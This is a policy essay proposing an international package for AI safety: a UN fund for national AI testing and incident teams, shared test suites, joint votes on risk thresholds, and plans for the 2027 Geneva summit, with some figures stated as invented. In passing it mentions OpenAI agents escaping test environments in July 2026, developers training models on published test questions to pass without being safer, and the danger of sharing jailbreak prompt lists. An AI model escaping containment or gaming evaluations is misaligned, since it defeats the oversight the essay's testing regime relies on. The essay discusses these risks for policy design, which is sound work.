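The fund that António Guterres proposed for the UN, which still has no known pledges, would mainly buy computing power and training. It could also pay for small national teams that test the AI used by banks and ministries, collect incident reports and warn other countries. Donors would have a selfish reason to contribute, because a method first used to attack a bank in Lusaka could be used in London a week later.

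The fund could give each team a start-up grant and then pay its running costs every year. Tying this money to trained staff and regular emergency exercises would be safer than tying it to the number of incidents reported, because paying for each report would encourage teams to exaggerate and paying for a clean record would encourage them to leave incidents unreported.

Donors could cheat by relabelling existing aid as new. A recipient could use the equipment it receives to watch its own journalists, or it could hide an incident that might scare off investors.

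The teams could also document harms that have little to do with frontier systems. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) argues that harms such as disinformation and exploitative data labelling are under-documented in developing countries, and proposes that those countries lead a review. That evidence is worth collecting, but a team of three could spend all its time on it. If donors want warnings about frontier risk, the fund has to reserve some money and staff for that work.

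### Shared testing tools

A working group proposed an AI Safety Commons before the New Delhi summit. In a more demanding version, institutes in rich countries would supply tests, software and training in exchange for other countries adding questions in their own languages and reporting how models behave in local use. This is the cheapest bargain and the easiest to start, since copying a test costs almost nothing.

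It is also easy to exploit. A government could use the tests without contributing anything, and a developer could train its model on the published questions so that the model passes without being any safer.

Some tests are dangerous to share. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) warns that sharing certain information across the international network of safety institutes could make leaks more likely and more damaging. A list of prompts that get past a model's safeguards, for instance, helps an attacker as much as a tester. The commons could publish its tests for language, bias and ordinary reliability, while institutes kept the biological and cyber tests in secure laboratories and invited testers from other countries to work there. Some governments would still see this arrangement as gatekeeping, with some justification.

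### Votes on risk thresholds

A risk threshold is the level of danger at which a developer must add safeguards or hold back a model. Ministers at the Seoul summit hoped to propose such thresholds, but later summits dropped the subject. A new attempt could give developing countries seats on the body that sets the thresholds. In return, those countries would defend the thresholds at the UN and apply them when buying or hosting AI.

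Giving developing countries votes costs donors no money, and it suits governments that mainly distrust the people in charge better than computing power does. Frontier states could cheat by agreeing on thresholds in private and bringing them to the board only for signature. A developing country could vote for an unsafe threshold in exchange for a data centre. If every change needed a majority in each group, neither frontier states nor developing countries could loosen a threshold alone, but tightening one would also be slow. Testing institutes would therefore need the power to tighten thresholds for a few months in an emergency.

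Blomquist and colleagues caution that collective responsibility must not weaken the accountability of leading developers and states. If a model causes a disaster, its developer shouldn't be able to escape blame because a hundred governments had approved the threshold.

### Protected time for each subject

The two-track summit that Velasco and colleagues proposed would divide time between frontier risk and development, and in return supporters of each subject would stop trying to crowd out the other. The previous, current and next hosts would coordinate the agenda as a "troika", with a small permanent staff and technical meetings between summits. Swissinfo (2026) reported that the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, so the troika for the Geneva summit would be India, Switzerland and the Emirates.

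A government can cheat by sending a junior official to the track it doesn't like. The proposal also leaves hosts with final authority over what their summits produce, so a host could let the frontier track meet and then ignore its conclusions.

Separate tracks would also make the subjects harder to link, because the people negotiating access would not be meeting with the people negotiating safety. Governments could address this by adopting both texts together or not at all, but each track could then hold up the other.

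### A package for New York and Geneva

These bargains work better together because votes and guarantees can protect recipients from some of the ways suppliers might cheat. The following package is an example with invented figures.

1. **Testing:** Before a developer releases a frontier model, a government institute tests whether it can help a novice make a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. Above an agreed threshold, the developer must fix the problem first.
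2. **Incidents:** Developers and governments report serious AI incidents within three days.
3. **Money:** A fund spends $300 million a year for three years. Two frontier states pay $75 million each and other rich states pay the remaining $150 million. Sixty poorer states receive $5 million each a year, of which $3 million is for computing power and training and $2 million is for a testing and incident team.
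4. **Recipients' duties:** Each recipient runs its team, buys only frontier models that have passed the tests, and refuses to host developers who avoid them.
5. **Decisions:** Donors and developing countries have equal numbers on a committee that runs the fund and sets the thresholds, and decisions need a majority of each group. Suppliers keep serving every member unless the committee suspends it for a breach.
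6. **Time:** Each subject gets half the negotiating time, and governments adopt both texts together.

The $900 million total is 30% of what Guterres asked for and somewhat more than the $695 million that the ozone treaty's members have just agreed on for their next three years.

The UN Global Dialogue comes first, in May 2027. It will take place alongside the annual UN forum on science, technology and innovation in New York (United Nations, 2026). The first Dialogue produced only a summary, so planning on a signed agreement would be unwise. Delegates could instead decide what the package would contain, including which abilities the institutes would test and what the fund would pay for.

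There is still time to arrange this package. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) noted in November that the new co-chairs were still shaping their plans, and suggested that the Scientific Panel's work guide them. The centre's earlier *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed six outcomes for the first two Dialogues, including a framework for evaluating frontier AI and another for capacity and access. Together, these two frameworks would cover much of the package.

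Willing governments could then sign in Geneva in June. Switzerland, the host, seems open to something of this kind. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) states that the aim is partnerships and initiatives whose effects outlast the summit. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes the programme as open enough to accommodate new developments and announces consultations in the months before the summit. Switzerland could use those consultations to bring companies and the G77's chair into the drafting.

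Donors would pay the first year's money into a trust account before the signing. Recipients would set up their teams by the end of 2027 and get their computing power as they did so. The 2028 summit in the Emirates would review the results and decide whether to continue.

### What each side would gain and pay

| Party | Gains | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier state, such as the United States or China | Warnings from 60 more countries, fewer places where developers can avoid tests, and more customers for tested models | $75 million a year, slower releases, and shared control of the thresholds |
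| Large emerging economy, such as India or Brazil | Votes on thresholds and money, training for its testers, and a more secure supply of models and computing power | The same tests for its own developers, less freedom to release powerful open models, and no money from the fund |
| Small low-income state, such as Malawi or Togo | $5 million a year, a testing and incident team, and a share in its group's votes | About $0.5 million a year of its own money, scarce skilled staff, and some dependence on foreign suppliers |

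A frontier state could easily afford the payment. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used $78 million worth of computing to train GPT-4, slightly more than one year's payment. Sharing control of the thresholds would be the harder concession. China might also object to the payment, because it has always avoided the financial duties of a developed country in the climate talks.

The large emerging economy may be the hardest to satisfy, because it could hope to build frontier AI itself. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which sharing technology with a state that is some way behind encourages it to join a race it would otherwise avoid. Sharing profits can have the opposite effect by making it less costly to lose. The package therefore offers this state votes, testing skills and a steady supply, but no help with training methods, and India might well say that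 this isn't enough.

A small state gains the most relative to its size, although $5 million a year won't transform its economy. Its main difficulty is staffing, because a team of ten could take most of the country's AI security specialists away from its banks and telephone companies.

### The package against the four conditions

The package partly meets the condition that the control be narrow and checkable by others. The two tested abilities are specific, and foreign institutes could repeat many of the tests once a model was on sale, but not on a model that a company used only internally. The OpenAI agents escaped from test environments in July 2026, so pre-release tests alone would not have been enough. The duty to report incidents covers this gap, but it depends on companies admitting what happened.

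On paper, payment and compliance depend on each other. A recipient loses money if it closes its team, and the committee can release the recipient from its duties if the money doesn't come. By contrast, the draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would require members to join a hotline, report dangerous development and protect whistleblowers, but on benefits it commits them only to "collaborate in good-faith", with no sum or date. A developing country would have little basis for complaint if the benefits never came.

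Recipients would help run the fund, which meets the third condition, provided that they can afford to send people who understand the subject.

The package mostly avoids spreading the danger because it pays for cloud access to tested models. No single recipient could train a frontier system on $3 million a year. But 60 of them together would have $180 million, more than twice the estimated cost of training GPT-4, so providers would still need to watch for large training runs. Someone could also use the cloud access to adapt an open model for an attack.

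### How late payment would break the package

Suppose the small state's team costs $2.5 million a year to run, of which the fund covers $2 million. If everything arrives on time, the state receives $5 million and spends $2.5 million, so it is $2.5 million better off, assuming the computing power and training are worth what they cost. If only half of the $5 million arrives and the state keeps its team, it gains nothing. If less than half arrives, it is better off leaving.

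Donors to the loss and damage fund had paid 54% of their pledges by February 2026. At that rate, the state would gain about $0.2 million a year, which would hardly justify passing a law.

Money that arrives in full but late can do nearly as much harm. If a payment due in January comes in October, and the government can fund the team for only three months, the team closes in April and its staff find other jobs. Suppose criminals then use an AI agent to attack the country's banks in June, and nobody reports it abroad. Legislators in a donor country notice that the recipient has stopped doing what it promised and hold back the next payment. Both sides have a fair complaint, and the other 59 recipients have reason to doubt whether they should hire anyone.

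A rule that pauses the recipient's duties when money is late would protect it from accusations of cheating, but it would not reopen the team or produce the missing report. It would be better for donors to always keep the next 12 months' money in the trust account, so that a missed payment would show up a year before any team had to close. This would tie up $300 million, which finance ministries dislike, but they might accept it for a fund this small.

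A frontier state that pays late loses almost nothing at first, since it may take months or years to notice the warnings it didn't get, while the small state feels the loss in the first quarter. That is the main reason to make frontier states deliver first.

### If the United States stays out

The United States rejects global governance of AI, and the committee's votes on thresholds closely resemble it. The rest of the package is easier for Washington to accept, because national institutes would do the testing and national laws would bind the developers. Washington also wants to promote American AI exports, and the fund would create new customers for them. It might sign a weaker version in which the committee only recommended thresholds and governments had to publish their reasons for departing from them. Barbados and Pakistan would get less than they want, but they would know when and why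 a frontier state had overruled them.

If the United States refused even that, the others could replace its $75 million but not its authority over many of the leading developers. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* suggests making access to markets conditional on meeting global standards. Sixty low-income countries would have little leverage here, but American companies would find it hard to ignore the EU, India and Brazil acting together. Companies could also sign directly, as they did in Seoul.

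Without either, the package would pay for testing and incident teams but put no limit on the models. That would still make hospitals and banks safer. But governments shouldn't call it an agreement on frontier risk, because that is how capacity building absorbs the original concern.

### A small agreement opened later, or a universal one from the start

Some people would rather skip these bargains and have the few most influential states agree among themselves. One of the four arrangements in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) is a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, which might suit the US but would leave out China. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes an initial coalition that includes China, with an early and credible promise that every other country can take part. All countries could join the moratorium on advanced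 AI, but only selected experts could work on the consortium's own research.

The table compares how much of the world's most powerful AI computing each route would cover. It starts from the Scientific Panel's estimate that the United States and China account for about 90%. The other percentages are invented, based on the assumptions that a closed agreement loses ten percentage points of coverage a year as other countries catch up and that a universal agreement takes three years to negotiate.

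| Route | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small and never opened | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Universal from the start | 0% | 0% | 0% | 95% | 95% |
| Small, then opened in year 3 | 90% | 80% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

On these assumptions, starting small and opening later is clearly best. The comparison overstates the case for the universal route, since a text that every country has to accept would probably be weaker. It may also overstate the case for opening later, because it assumes that the founders will open the agreement and that outsiders will then join.

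Once the founders of an agreement have the limits they want, outsiders have little left to bargain with. The founders could then demand harsh terms or decide to keep others out. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that an agreement between the United States and China could give other states a powerful incentive to sign. It also describes a scheme in which certified states restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. That would bring in reluctant countries quickly, but it could also punish a poor country that wanted to comply and had nobody to run the tests. To avoid this, help with testing would have to come before the trade restrictions.

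People defend rules better if they helped write them, as those who favour a universal agreement from the start argue, but not every country has to be present on the first day for that to happen. The founders could put the terms of entry into the original text, including the fund, the votes and an opening date. Any limits on sales to outsiders could expire if the agreement has not opened by that date, while the safety tests continue. The founders would then lose limits they care about if they failed to open the agreement, which makes their promise to do so easier to believe. The G77 could negotiate the terms of entry through the UN Dialogue while the frontier states worked on the limits.

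The narrow deal on AI incidents that the United States and China made in September 2026 could be a starting point. Rivals can share warnings without sharing technology. Dennis and colleagues point out that the United States already gives satellite-tracking data to other governments, including China's, to prevent collisions in space. If the two countries opened their incident channel to others and helped pay for the teams that would staff it there, small states would benefit before anyone asked them to sign a safety accord.
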